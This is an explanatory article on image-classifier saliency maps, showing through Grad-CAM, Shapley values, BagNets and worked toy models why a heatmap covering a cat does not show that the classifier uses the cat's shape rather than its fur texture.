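# Why saliency maps of texture-reliant models still highlight the whole object

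## Image classifiers, heatmaps and visual cues

A saliency map, or heatmap, scores each location in an image by its importance to a model's output. The scores usually appear as colors laid over the image, so that the important areas stand out. Engineers and researchers use heatmaps to check image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a photograph.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) gave a classifier a photograph of a cat and a dog and computed a heatmap for each of two labels. The heatmap for "tiger cat" highlighted the cat and left out the dog, while the heatmap for "boxer" highlighted the dog. They wrote that the first map easily locates the cat, but that at such low resolution it remains unclear why the network predicts "tiger cat" in particular. The cat's outline, ears, striped fur and color all occupy the same area of the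 photograph, so highlighting that area doesn't show which of them the classifier used. The correct interpretation of a heatmap depends on how the classifier computes its answer and on what the heatmap's scores measure.

### Classifiers, class scores and receptive fields

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes one number for each class on a fixed list. This number is the class score, or logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

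$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified an ordinary photograph of a cat as "tabby cat" with 71.1% probability, "grey fox" with 17.3% and "Siamese cat" with 3.3%. The network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs with labels from 1,000 classes. Many attribution methods use the class score rather than the probability because a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

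In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) divide an image classifier into a feature extractor, which turns the image into intermediate values, and a classifier head, which turns those values into a prediction. In a convolutional network, the feature extractor is a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters across its input. A filter is a grid of weights, so one that covers 3 by 3 pixels of a color image has 27, nine for each color channel (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The output is a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to stripes does so anywhere in the image. Pooling steps between the layers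 shrink the maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can affect it. A unit in a first layer of 3-by-3 filters has a receptive field of 3 by 3 pixels. A unit in a second such layer combines nine neighboring units of the first, so its receptive field is 5 by 5. Pooling makes receptive fields grow faster, and in deep networks the last convolutional units can draw on most or all of the image. Geirhos and colleagues note that a network whose receptive fields stop at 9, 17 or 33 pixels cannot use long-range spatial relationships, such as where a cat's tail is in relation to its head. A network with large receptive fields can use such relationships, but does not necessarily do so.

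### How attribution methods compute a heatmap

An attribution method computes a heatmap from a model and an image. The methods differ in what they count as a pixel's contribution. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) lists sensitivity, relevance, local influence, Shapley values and filter activations among the definitions in use.

The input gradient is the oldest of the methods described here that rest on derivatives of the score. Simonyan and colleagues started from a model in which the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values. In that case the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score:

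$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{\text{channel}} |w_{ij,\text{channel}}|$$

For each pixel, the heatmap $M$ keeps the largest absolute derivative of the score among the three color channels. A high value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

Sensitivity to small changes can miss a cue that the model uses. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient method gives the input no credit, although the input is the whole reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the derivatives along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$, for images usually an all-black picture,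 to the actual image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the sum is exactly 1. In general, the pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's output $F$ for the image and its output for the baseline. The choice of baseline affects the map. With a black baseline, the first factor is zero for any black pixel, so the blackest parts of a black cat score zero regardless of how the model uses them.

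Grad-CAM, the method behind the cat-and-dog heatmap, works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, usually the last one. It has four steps:

1. Compute the derivative of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every value in every feature map $A^k$.
2. Average the derivatives over all $Z$ positions in each map, which gives one weight per map, or channel: $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$.
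3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative values to zero, an operation known as ReLU: $L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by interpolation (upsampling).

Step 3 removes the locations that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because such locations probably belong to other objects, and without it the maps sometimes covered more than the target object. For VGG and AlexNet, two common networks of the time, the map before enlargement has only 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 16 pixels across, which is why these maps look soft and blob-like. The weights in step 2 are the same at every location. A location scores high when channels that raise the class score are active there, but the map doesn't show which channels those were.

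In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used occlusion, which needs no derivatives. They slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The drop measures the effect of losing everything under the square at once, including contours, fur and color.

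Shapley-based methods also remove parts of the image, but in many combinations. They borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. For images the players are often superpixels, small regions of similar neighboring pixels. If $N$ is the set of regions and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the regions in $S$ are present, region $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

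This is the average gain from adding region $i$, taken over all possible orders of adding the regions. Suppose the score is 0 with nothing visible, 4 with only the cat's head, 2 with only its body and 10 with both. The head adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 6. The body adds 2 or 6, so its contribution is 4. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on this rule. They proved that it is the only way to divide the output among the regions that meets three conditions, one of which is that the contributions add up to the output. A network cannot process an image with missing regions, so SHAP approximates a region's absence, for example by filling in values from other images and averaging the outputs. The number of combinations doubles with each added region, so in practice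 SHAP also uses sampling or a regression that needs fewer runs of the model.

These procedures can disagree about the same model. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley rule gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean the same ordering of image patches and 0 no relation. This agreement is weak, though it was higher than for the three other methods they tested. Zhou and colleagues conclude that each method describes a mathematical property of the model, and that interpreting this property as "importance" needs its own justification.

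### Shape, texture and color

All these methods score locations in an image. To describe what a classifier uses at a location, vision researchers name the possible cues, such as shape or texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) separates shape, texture and color, and divides shape into global and local.

The global shape of a cat is the outline of the whole animal and the arrangement of its parts, with the head in front of the body, four legs below and a tail behind. Local shape consists of the contours and parts visible within a small patch of the image, such as the triangle of one ear, an eye or a paw. Texture is the fine, repeated pattern of the surface, which for a cat is the fur and its stripes. Color is the orange or grey of the coat, whatever its pattern.

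The boundaries between the cues are blurry. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. By that definition, a picture filled with bottles side by side is a texture, even though a single bottle is an object with a shape. Similarly, twenty stripes on a cat form a pattern, but the edge of each stripe is a contour in a small patch. Their term "object shape" covers both the silhouette and the contours inside it that describe the animal's three-dimensional form.

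The visual cues on a cat overlap, which is the main fact to know when reading heatmaps. Its fur and color both fill its outline. Brendel and Bethge (2019) found in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* that small patches carry enough evidence for high accuracy, even without information about how they are arranged.

### Controlled transformations, reliance and cue preference

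A controlled transformation alters one cue in an image while leaving the others as intact as possible. Conversion to greyscale removes color and keeps the contours and the fur pattern. Patch shuffling cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them, which destroys shape and keeps texture and color. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 3-by-3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels across, which break up the cat's outline but can leave an ear or an eye whole. A 6-by-6 grid gives squares of about 37 pixels and cuts through many of the parts too. Burgert and colleagues weaken texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar color. This smooths the fur and mostly spares strong edges.

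No such change is perfectly clean. Burgert and colleagues measured the side effects on 800 ImageNet photographs, on scales where the unaltered image scores 1:

| Transformation | Texture that remains | Shape that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffling, 6-by-6 grid | 1.000 | 0.176 |
| Bilateral filter | 0.521 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.349 | 0.662 |

The bilateral filter removes about half of the measured texture and about a fifth of the measured shape. Ordinary (Gaussian) blur removes more of both. Patch shuffling adds straight edges between the squares, and a model may react to those edges as well as to the loss of shape.

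Such transformations can measure reliance, or how much a model's performance depends on a cue, by dividing its accuracy on the altered images by its accuracy on the originals. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% when the images lose their color keeps half of its accuracy and relies heavily on color. Cue preference is the cue that a model follows when two cues in one image point to different classes, as in the cue-conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues, which put elephant skin on the shape of a cat. A model may prefer one cue in a conflict but depend heavily on another in normal photographs, where the cues don't conflict. Burgert and colleagues argue that the model may follow the preferred cue because it is more conspicuous in the composite picture.

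### From the location to the manner of recognition

Heatmaps do expose some models that have learned the wrong thing. Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles after adding a white 5-by-5-pixel square to the top-left corner of every training image of an automobile. The square was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. The network reached 98.0% accuracy on test images with the square and 63.0% on images without it. For images with the square, the highest score fell inside the square in every Grad-CAM map and in 96% of input-gradient maps. The shortcut was easy to spot in the heatmaps because the square lay away from the object.

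Successes like this encourage people to trust a map that does cover the object. Researchers have done so since the methods were introduced. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to mark the object's location, and used their maps to draw boxes around objects. Zeiler and Fergus asked whether their model identified the object or only used its surroundings. They took the drop in probability when the grey square covered the object as clear evidence that the model localized it. Both are reasonable conclusions about location. Selvaraju and colleagues later asked 54 online workers to compare two networks by their heatmaps, on images that both networks had labeled correctly. With a sharper variant of Grad-CAM, the workers rated the more accurate network as more reliable, by 1.27 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The maps therefore carried some information about the quality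 of the networks, but the ratings do not show which cues either network used.

People recognize objects mainly by shape, so a viewer who sees a heatmap highlighting a whole cat easily assumes, from that alone, that the classifier does the same.

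## How local texture evidence produces a heatmap over the object

A classifier that has no information about an object's overall shape can still produce a heatmap that covers the object. Brendel and Bethge built such classifiers, called BagNets, which score small patches of a photograph separately and then average the scores. The average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so the network can't detect whether a cat's head is attached to its body.

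The name refers to bag-of-features models, which were among the most successful image classifiers before deep learning. These models counted how often certain local patterns occurred in an image but ignored their positions, much as a word count ignores word order. Their top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images whose true label is among the five highest-scoring classes, reached 75%.

### An average of patch scores

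A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1-by-1 filters replace most of the 3-by-3 filters. A 1-by-1 filter combines only the channels at a single position, so the receptive fields stay small. Brendel and Bethge trained versions with receptive fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of an image 224 pixels wide. Brendel and Bethge explain in the notes to their code that limiting the receptive field is equivalent to splitting the image into patches.

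For each patch $p$ the network computes a list of 2,048 feature values, $f_p$. A linear classifier multiplies these values by the weights $w_c$ for class $c$ and adds a constant $b_c$, which gives the patch score $s_c(p)$. With $N$ patches, the class score is

$$S_c = w_c \cdot \Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} f_p\Bigr) + b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\bigl(w_c \cdot f_p + b_c\bigr) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} s_c(p)$$

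The expressions are equal because averaging and the classifier are both linear, so their order doesn't matter. The heatmap for class $c$ is the grid of patch scores, and each value divided by $N$ is exactly what that patch adds to the class score. Computing it requires no baseline and no derivative that might vanish. So if a BagNet's heatmap covers the object, the evidence came from patches there, and the coverage is not an artifact of a faulty attribution method. But the map is exact only down to the level of the patch. It doesn't divide a patch's score among its pixels, or between the fur and the contours in it.

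An ordinary ResNet-50 also ends with an average and a linear classifier, so the same formula holds, but its features $f_p$ at one position can draw on most of the image. A high score at the cat's flank may therefore reflect something at its head. Grad-CAM on the last layer of either network gives the same grid of scores, up to a constant and a scale factor, with the negative values removed. However, a high value is guaranteed to reflect evidence within a few pixels of the marked position only in the BagNet.

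### Why the evidence falls on the object

Suppose a photograph consists of 100 separate patches and a cat covers 30 of them. Each patch of fur scores 10 for "cat", and each patch of the plain wall behind the cat scores 0. The class score is the average over all 100 patches, which is 3, and the heatmap highlights the 30 patches on the cat. The highlighted area has the outline of a cat because the fur ends where the cat ends. Rearranging the patches at random would scatter the highlighted ones but leave the class score at 3.

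Training explains why fur scores high and the wall does not. A high "cat" score for a kind of patch lowers the training error only if such patches are more common in photographs of cats than in other photographs. Tabby fur is, but walls and grass appear behind many kinds of object, so they do little to separate the classes. Training on labels alone is therefore enough to concentrate the evidence on the object, even if the network has no notion of what an object is.

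This strategy works well on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. The latter is about the level of AlexNet, which isn't restricted to small patches. Geirhos and colleagues give 92.9% for a standard ResNet-50 and 70.0% for the BagNet with 9-pixel patches.

Brendel and Bethge showed heatmaps for ten randomly chosen test images. Most of the evidence lay around the objects or on informative details, such as the glowing edges of a carved pumpkin or the eyes and legs of animals. The networks largely ignored backgrounds, such as the forest behind a deer. Ten images that the researchers judged by eye are a small sample, but they are enough to show that a heatmap can focus on the object even when the model has no access to global shape.

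### Local shape within a patch

BagNets can use local shapes as well as texture, because a 33-pixel patch has room for an eye or a beak. Brendel and Bethge searched the validation images for the patches with the highest scores for each class. Some showed what most people would call texture, such as the lettering on book jackets, while others showed small parts with a definite form. The network identified flamingos by their beaks, and so tended to confuse them with storks. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people who catch a tench tend to hold it up for the camera.

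Experiments with repainted images support the same conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches, trained on normal photographs, scored 86.4% on normal photographs but 4.2% on the repainted ones, because repainting had destroyed nearly all the evidence it had learned to use. The same kind of network trained on repainted images scored 48.9% on them, where guessing would give 0.5%. The surface pattern in those images had no connection with the label, so the network must have found other evidence inside its patches, most likely pieces of contour. A network with 9-pixel patches, which have little room for contours, scored only 10.0% after the same training.

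BagNets therefore separate global shape from local features but leave texture and local shape mixed together. Researchers disagree about which of these two matters more in ordinary networks. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they suppressed texture, but only 28% when they suppressed local shape.

### How closely ordinary networks resemble BagNets

BagNets can help explain ordinary networks only if the two work in somewhat similar ways. Brendel and Bethge looked for similarities by scrambling images, masking parts of them and testing whether distant parts interact.

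A texture-synthesis algorithm scrambled the images. It runs a photograph through VGG-16, multiplies each pair of feature maps within a layer, and sums the products over all positions. The sums record which features occur together but not where. The algorithm then adjusts a second image until its sums match those of the photograph. The second image ends up with the same local patterns in a jumbled arrangement, and people find many of these texturized images hard to recognize. VGG-16 scored 90.1% on the clean images and 79.4% on the texturized ones, so it kept 88% of its accuracy without the global shape.

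This is strong evidence about VGG-16 but weak evidence about other networks. The algorithm preserves exactly the statistics that VGG-16 computes, which favors that network. Brendel and Bethge also note that the procedure does not work for ResNet and DenseNet, for reasons researchers did not fully understand.

In a more direct test of heatmaps, Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels that a heatmap ranked highest, about an eighth of the image, and measured how much probability an ordinary network still gave to its leading class. For ResNet-50, the average probability was 0.263 when the heatmap came from the 17-pixel BagNet, and 0.379 when it came from the best of four attribution methods applied to ResNet-50 itself. The BagNet's heatmap therefore better identified the areas that ResNet-50 needed, even though the BagNet is a different network with no access to global shape.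 The two networks may still have used different cues in those areas.

The interaction test asks whether the effect of one image part depends on the others. In a BagNet it doesn't. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five unconnected wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than a regular photograph of a bicycle, because the network ignores whether there is a frame between the wheels. To measure this, let $\ell(x)$ be the class score for image $x$, and let $\delta_i$ be the change that masks part $i$. If the parts do not interact, then

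$$\ell(x) - \ell\Bigl(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Bigr) = \sum_i \bigl(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\bigr)$$

The left side is the drop in score when all the parts are masked at once. The right side is the sum of the drops when each part is masked alone. For a BagNet, the two sides are equal as long as the masked parts are further apart than the width of a patch, because no patch then contains pieces of two masked parts.

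The cat from the Shapley example shows how the equation can fail. Masking the head lowers the score from 10 to 2 and masking the body lowers it from 10 to 4, so the separate drops add up to 14. Masking both lowers it to 0, a drop of only 10, because part of the score came from having the head and the body together.

Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of squares and took every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image. They replaced these squares with their average color, first one at a time and then all together, and computed the correlation between the two sides of the equation. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, which were also less sensitive to masking small patches. Brendel and Bethge took this as a sign that deeper networks take larger spatial relationships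 into account. However, an interaction doesn't necessarily mean that a network uses shape, because a network whose score levels off once enough fur is visible would also violate the equation.

For a more specific test, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures that differ only in the arrangement of the same 16 square pieces, in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. For example, the pieces depict a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it classifies both pictures correctly among nine categories, so guessing succeeds about 1% of the time.

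| Network | Pairs with both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets (9, 17 and 33 pixels) | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, trained on images with captions | 77.8% |

The last three are vision transformers, a newer type of network that can exchange information between distant patches at every layer. When Doshi and colleagues limited this exchange to patches one or two steps apart in the middle layers of DINOv2, the model's score fell sharply, but blocking the exchange between nearby patches had almost no effect. The comparison with BagNets therefore fits VGG-16 well and ResNet-50 fairly well, but some recent models can clearly recognize an arrangement of parts. These results don't show whether such models depend on this ability in an ordinary photograph, where the fur and face are already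 enough to identify the animal.

### When the map does not cover the whole object

Texture evidence fills the object only if the texture covers the object fairly evenly, if many patches contribute and if the background looks different. The imaginary photograph with 100 patches, 30 of them on the cat, illustrates what happens otherwise:

| Situation | Patch scores for "cat" | Class score | Highlighted area |
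|---|---|---|---|
| Fur counts equally everywhere | 30 patches at 10, the rest at 0 | 3 | The whole cat |
| Only the markings on the face count | 5 patches at 60, the rest at 0 | 3 | The face |
| One patch is enough | 1 patch at 300, the rest at 0 | 3 | A single square |
| The cat lies on a rug of the same fur | 100 patches at 10 | 10 | The whole image |

An object's texture is often more distinctive in some places than in others. The stripes on a tabby's flank may be distinctive while its white belly resembles many other things, so the heatmap covers the flank. A viewer might conclude from this that the network recognizes a body part, when it has only responded to the most distinctive piece of coat.

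In a model that averages patch scores, a single patch can decide the classification because nothing limits how high it can score. This doesn't seem to be the usual case for BagNets. Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch score in the 33-pixel network with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original. Counting favorable patches therefore preserved most of the network's accuracy, and an object with an even texture supplies many such patches.

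In the rug example, the matching background spreads the evidence over the whole image and raises the class score from 3 to 10. Burgert and colleagues make a related criticism of the cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, because the texture fills the background as well as the object. A network that adds up local evidence therefore receives far more for the texture than for the shape. In ordinary photographs, the misleading texture may belong to another object. Both a BagNet and VGG-16 misclassified Brendel and Bethge's image of a cleaver beside sliced cucumber. The BagNet's evidence for its answer, "granny smith", came from the cucumber's green, apple-like edges.

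### Patch-based models of 2025 and 2026

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) applied BagNet's averaging approach to chest X-rays. It divided each image into an 8-by-8 grid, ran the same network on each of the 64 squares and averaged the scores. Averaged over ten findings, the patch model had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same network on whole images. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. Evidence from separate squares was therefore enough for most of these diagnoses, though pneumonia was an exception.

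The model's heatmaps are exact at the level of the squares, yet their highest point lay inside the area that radiologists had marked in only 48.5% of cases. In an X-ray that the model wrongly labeled as showing a collapsed lung, the map traced a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. That shortcut was confined to one part of the image, but Wienholt and colleagues warn that a bias in the contrast or texture of the entire X-ray would affect all squares alike and give a nearly uniform map, as the rug does in the cat example. They add that their maps do not identify which visual concept within a square produced its score.

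Vision transformers are harder to treat in this way because they mix information from different patches. A transformer represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token, and repeatedly updates every token with information from the others. A separate class token gathers the information used for the final answer. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) removed the exchange between image tokens, so that only the class token collects information from them. The class score then becomes a sum of patch contributions. Their larger model put the correct class first for 75.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 81.1% for a comparable ordinary transformer. The 33-pixel BagNet reached 61.3% in tests by Doshi and colleagues.

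The separation is less strict than in a BagNet, because the weight that the class token gives to one patch also depends on the other patches. On photographs of birds, the center of the heatmap fell inside the box around the bird 93.4% of the time. This test is lenient, because even a uniform map has its center in the middle of the picture, where the bird often is. The maps stayed on the object whether or not the prediction was right. Jeanneret and colleagues state that the maps show where the model made its decision but not which features it used.

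In transformers with the usual mixing between patches, high patch scores need not fall on the object. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, applied the final classifier to each image token and compared the average score on the object with the average on the background. The object scored higher in 98.4% of images for a standard ViT-B/16 classifier, but in only 2.0% for a version of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Some accurate classifiers also had inverted maps, in which the background usually scores higher, including the small transformer DeiT-S/16, where the object scored higher in 1.4% of images. Schaffer and colleagues also proved, for a simple task and a one-layer transformer, that different weights can implement the same optimal rule but produce opposite maps. A model with an inverted map may still use the object, because mixing can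 carry information from the object into background tokens.

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much information moves in this way. They tested transformers that explain their answers by crediting evidence to parts, such as a bird's head or wing. When they blanked out a part, most of these models still credited it with 62% or more of its original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the image. When they restricted each part's evidence to its own pixels, one such model's accuracy on 200 bird species fell from 88.8% to 55.9%.

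Tomczyk and colleagues then built a classifier that avoids the problem. It scores six parts of the object in isolation, adds a separate term for each pair of parts, and sums everything to get the class score. Its accuracy on the birds was 91.9%, compared with 92.6% for the same model with unrestricted mixing. At an earlier stage of construction, adding the pair terms raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, so isolated parts carried nearly all the evidence needed to tell the species apart. A part as large as a wing has both shape and plumage, and its score does not separate the two. They also removed the background before classification, so all the model's evidence falls on the bird regardless of the cues it uses.

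## What a heatmap can and cannot tell apart

A viewer who sees a heatmap cover a cat, and concludes that the classifier recognizes cats by their shape, has gone through four steps:

1. The heatmap is accurate, so its scores correctly report whatever the attribution method defines as importance.
2. The high scores lie on the cat.
3. Therefore the classifier uses the cat and not its surroundings.
4. Therefore the classifier uses the cat's shape.

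A heatmap can mislead even before anyone uses it to draw a conclusion about shape. Some attribution methods are inaccurate. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) cites earlier findings that several of them produced similar heatmaps for a trained network and for a network with random weights. Whether the high scores lie "on the cat" also depends partly on the color scale and on what the viewer counts as high. In a transformer that mixes information between patches, evidence credited to the cat's patches may have come from the background.

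Even when a heatmap is accurate and the classifier really does use the cat it highlights, the classifier may not be using the cat's shape, because the same pixels also contain its fur and color. Inferring that it uses shape requires assuming that a classifier can use an object only by using its shape. BagNets are a counterexample, since their heatmaps are exact at the level of the patch and fall mostly on the object, yet the models have no access to global shape.

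### Three models with the same heatmap

An example small enough to check by hand shows how models that work differently can share a heatmap. The image is a 4-by-4 grid of patches. Four patches show fur and form a 2-by-2 block, which stands for the cat, and the other twelve show a plain wall. Three models compute a "cat" score for it:

- Model T (texture) adds 0.0625 for every fur patch, wherever the patch is.
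- Model S (shape) outputs 0.25 if four fur patches form a 2-by-2 block, and 0 otherwise.
- Model M (minimum) outputs 0.25 if there is at least one fur patch anywhere, and 0 otherwise.

All three give the image a score of 0.25. Model T works like a BagNet that scores each fur patch 1 and each wall patch 0 and averages the 16 scores.

The Shapley value of a patch is its average contribution over all orders of adding the patches. In model T, a fur patch contributes 0.0625 regardless of when it is added. In model S, it contributes 0.25 if it is the last of the four fur patches added, and nothing otherwise. It is last in a quarter of the orders, so its average contribution is 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. In model M, it contributes 0.25 only if it is the first of the four, which also happens in a quarter of the orders. Every fur patch therefore scores 0.0625 in all three models, every wall patch scores 0,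 and the heatmaps are identical.

The scores agree across the three models because they are fully determined by three of the conditions that define the Shapley value, listed in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). A patch that never affects the output must score zero, so the wall patches all score zero. Patches with interchangeable effects must score the same, so the four fur patches have equal scores. The scores must also add up to the total of 0.25. Any method that meets these conditions must therefore give each fur patch 0.0625 in all three models.

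Integrated gradients gives the same result. Let $x_1, \dots, x_4$ be the visibility of the fur patches, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible). The models then have these smooth versions:

$$T = \frac{x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4}{16}, \qquad S = \frac{x_1x_2x_3x_4}{4}, \qquad M = \frac{1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)(1-x_3)(1-x_4)}{4}$$

On the straight path from a baseline without fur to the full image, all four visibilities have the same value $\alpha$. Adding up the derivatives along the path gives each fur patch

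$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{16}\,d\alpha \;=\; \int_0^1 \frac{\alpha^3}{4}\,d\alpha \;=\; \int_0^1 \frac{(1-\alpha)^3}{4}\,d\alpha \;=\; \frac{1}{16} = 0.0625$$

The first integral is for model T, the second for S and the third for M. Model S's score rises mostly near the end of the path and model M's mostly near the beginning, but the integral gives only the total.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the Shapley value can't show the difference because it divides the value of each interaction equally among the features involved. In model S, the whole 0.25 belongs to the four patches jointly, but dividing it by four makes it look like four separate contributions. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a similar example with the function $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, where the features are independent and average zero. When all three features equal 1, each has a Shapley value of 1, although changing $X_2$ or $X_3$ affects the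 output twice as much as changing $X_1$.

Hiding or moving the patches produces different results for the three models:

| Test | Model T | Model S | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each fur patch | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Drop in score after hiding one fur patch | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Drop in score after hiding two fur patches | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Drop in score after hiding all four | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
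| Score after moving the fur patches apart | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

An occlusion heatmap shows how much the score drops when each patch is hidden alone. The drops for T and S differ by a factor of four, but their heatmaps can look the same because plotting software often rescales each one to its own maximum. Both then show four equally bright patches on a dark wall. The map for model M is blank, although its score comes entirely from the fur. Zhou and colleagues describe the same problem for a function that needs only one of two inputs. Removing either input alone has no effect, so each looks useless.

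Hiding several patches at once (joint occlusion) distinguishes model T from model S even if the scale is unknown. Hiding two patches instead of one doubles the drop in model T but leaves it unchanged in model S. In model M, the drop appears only once all the fur patches are hidden.

But such an interaction need not depend on how the patches are arranged. Another model, C, counts fur patches and outputs 0.25 if there are at least four anywhere in the image. C and S give the same score whichever patches of the original image are hidden, so any heatmap computed only by hiding patches in place is the same for both, with or without rescaling. Moving the patches apart distinguishes the models, because S's score falls to 0 while C's stays at 0.25.

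Doshi and colleagues apply this rearrangement test to more realistic pictures, called visual anagrams. SigLIP did far better on them than the ViT-B/16 trained on labels, although the two had similar ImageNet accuracy (74.96% and 76.35%, respectively). High accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't show that a model uses shape either.

Doshi and colleagues also took DINOv2's heatmap for one picture of a pair and rearranged its squares in the same way as the pieces of the picture. If DINOv2 scored each piece separately, as model T does, the rearranged heatmap for a given class would match that class's heatmap for the other picture. The maps did not match, but this is only weak evidence that the arrangement mattered, because the two pictures show different animals, and maps for different classes can differ even in a model like T.

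### Where a model looks and what it sees there

Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, distinguishes "where" from "what". An attribution method shows which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not which features of those parts matter. In Fel's example, someone could know that a classifier uses the shape of an animal's ears without knowing whether it responds to pointed or round ears, or to ears with a narrow or a broad base. A heatmap that highlights the ears doesn't even show that their shape matters, since the classifier might be using their fur. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an earlier example, a picture for which heatmaps alone don't explain why the label should be a dog or a musical instrument.

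Fel tested the practical consequences with 1,150 online participants. They looked at five images and a network's answers, either with or without heatmaps, then used what they had learned to predict its answers for seven new images shown without heatmaps. Each person did this three times. The study compared six attribution methods on three tasks, with about 240 people per task after screening.

The first task used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the last round, participants correctly predicted 62.9% of its answers without heatmaps and 84.1% with Grad-CAM. In the second task, participants predicted how a network classified leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The best methods improved participants' accuracy by about 13% relative to no heatmaps, averaged over the rounds.

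The third task involved kit foxes and red foxes, two ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 often confused. None of the six methods helped on this task. In the last round, participants without heatmaps correctly predicted 58.8% of the answers, and those with Grad-CAM predicted 54.1%.

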